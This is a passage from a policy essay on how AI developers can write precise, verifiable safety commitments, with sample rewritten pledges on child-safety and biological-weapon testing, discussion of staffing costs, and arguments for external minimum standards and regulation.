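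A condition can also push a company to do more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about the competitor, and the company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether conditions like this hold.

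If nobody can check whether a commitment's condition has been met, the commitment is almost as hard to enforce as a vague one. Drafters could avoid this by choosing a public event as the trigger. For instance, a company could promise that within 90 days of a competitor publishing a better safeguard, it will either adopt that safeguard or explain why it hasn't.

### Two pledges rewritten

One of the vaguest White House commitments is a promise to protect children. Wang and colleagues point out that it could mean blocking sexual images of children or monitoring how young children use chatbots, which are very different tasks. They recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to what a particular company does, and open to public verification. They think companies can keep such commitments readable by putting the details in an appendix. They also cite the 2024 White House commitments on sexual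 images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different platforms.

Suppose a small company makes a homework chatbot for teenagers and has a safety team of four. It could replace the promise to protect children with this:

> Before each major release, our head of child safety will have two testers each review the chatbot's answers in 500 sample conversations about self-harm, sex and meeting strangers. If more than five answers break our published rules, we will delay the release until we have fixed the problem and repeated the test. We will publish the results on release day. If we skip the test, we will announce it within seven days. We will give 30 days' notice before weakening this commitment.

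If each tester spends six minutes on each conversation, the review takes 100 hours. That leaves 50 of the 150 hours calculated earlier for settling disagreements and writing up the results. The test won't catch every danger, but a parent can find out exactly what the company committed to check and whether it did.

The overreaching pledge is Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Nobody knew how to measure those risks reliably, and the measures for the most capable models were ones the company didn't expect to have in time. A small developer could promise something much narrower:

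> Before we release a model, our head of security will have an outside expert spend 40 hours trying to get it to help make a biological weapon. If the expert succeeds, or can't tell how dangerous the answers are, we will hold the release until a repeat test finds that the model gives no serious help. We will publish a summary of the result on release day. This test does not show that the risk is acceptable. We cannot protect our model from theft by a state-backed attacker.

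The developer still has to consider whether it could survive a delay. If it has enough money for three months and fixing the problem could take six, it probably can't keep this promise, however many staff it has. It should find more money, plan a less capable model, or not make the promise.

The narrower pledge protects people from far fewer dangers than Anthropic's would have if the company had been able to keep it. Its last two sentences describe what is missing but leave open whether a company in that position should be building such a model at all.

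### Does this excuse low ambition?

Critics can reasonably object that a company chooses its own capacity. If safety requires twelve commitments that each take 150 hours per six-week cycle, the team needs 1,800 hours per cycle, or eight people instead of four. At an assumed $300,000 each, the four extra people would cost $1.2 million a year, which is 0.24% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. When such a company says it lacks the capacity, it has usually decided not to pay for it.

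Some kinds of capacity can't be bought, or can't be bought soon enough. A surgeon who has no anaesthetist postpones the operation rather than promising a more modest anaesthetic. On this view, a developer that can't protect a dangerous model should likewise delay building it rather than write a policy that fits the protection it has. Critics could add that companies are already using realism as an excuse, and point to the four weakened pledges to pause reported in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

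Defenders of modest commitments can reply that an ambitious promise doesn't create staff or safeguards either. If two companies each have four people doing the same work, the one that makes twelve commitments doesn't protect people any better than the one that makes six, and it may mislead more people. This is a good argument against publishing all twelve commitments, but not against hiring four more people.

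A company should first work out which safeguards the danger calls for and what they would cost. If it starts with what its current staff can manage, it won't discover that it has too few people. A company that can't provide the safeguards has to find the money, make the activity less dangerous, or wait. Its capacity should determine only how it words the commitment.

Waiting is harder to justify if competitors will carry on regardless, as Anthropic has argued. In that case, the company can at least publish the gap between what it does and what it thinks is necessary. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry roughly do this by giving governments a list of protections that Anthropic considers necessary but can't promise to provide alone. The list makes people safer only if somebody acts on it, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own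 argument.

A minimum standard set by outsiders would deal with this problem more directly, because a company could no longer avoid the most important safeguards by pretending to have little capacity. Governments don't let a restaurant serve meat it can't refrigerate, even if the owner is honest about lacking fridges. Under a similar standard for AI, a developer that fell short would have to stop or improve, and one that met it could still decide which further promises it was able to keep. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

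Outsiders can also set the wrong minimum standard. They know less than the companies about new models, and a rule that suits one generation may be useless for the next. Small developers may struggle with the cost, and Anthropic suggests sparing them unnecessary work. But the danger depends on the model, not the size of the team, so a four-person company with a very dangerous model shouldn't get a lower standard. There are also too few people to check compliance. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations review companies' risk assessments, and Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by committing to work with them.

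Regulators can start before settling the hardest technical questions. They could require each commitment to have a named owner, defined evidence, a log of misses and a notice period, because none of these depends on knowing which safeguard works best. They could also require companies to report how many hours they spend on safety work before each release, which an auditor can check against payroll records. A company could still fill the hours with useless work, but it would find it harder to claim it had done all it could if it had four people working on safety and had hired four hundred to build the model.
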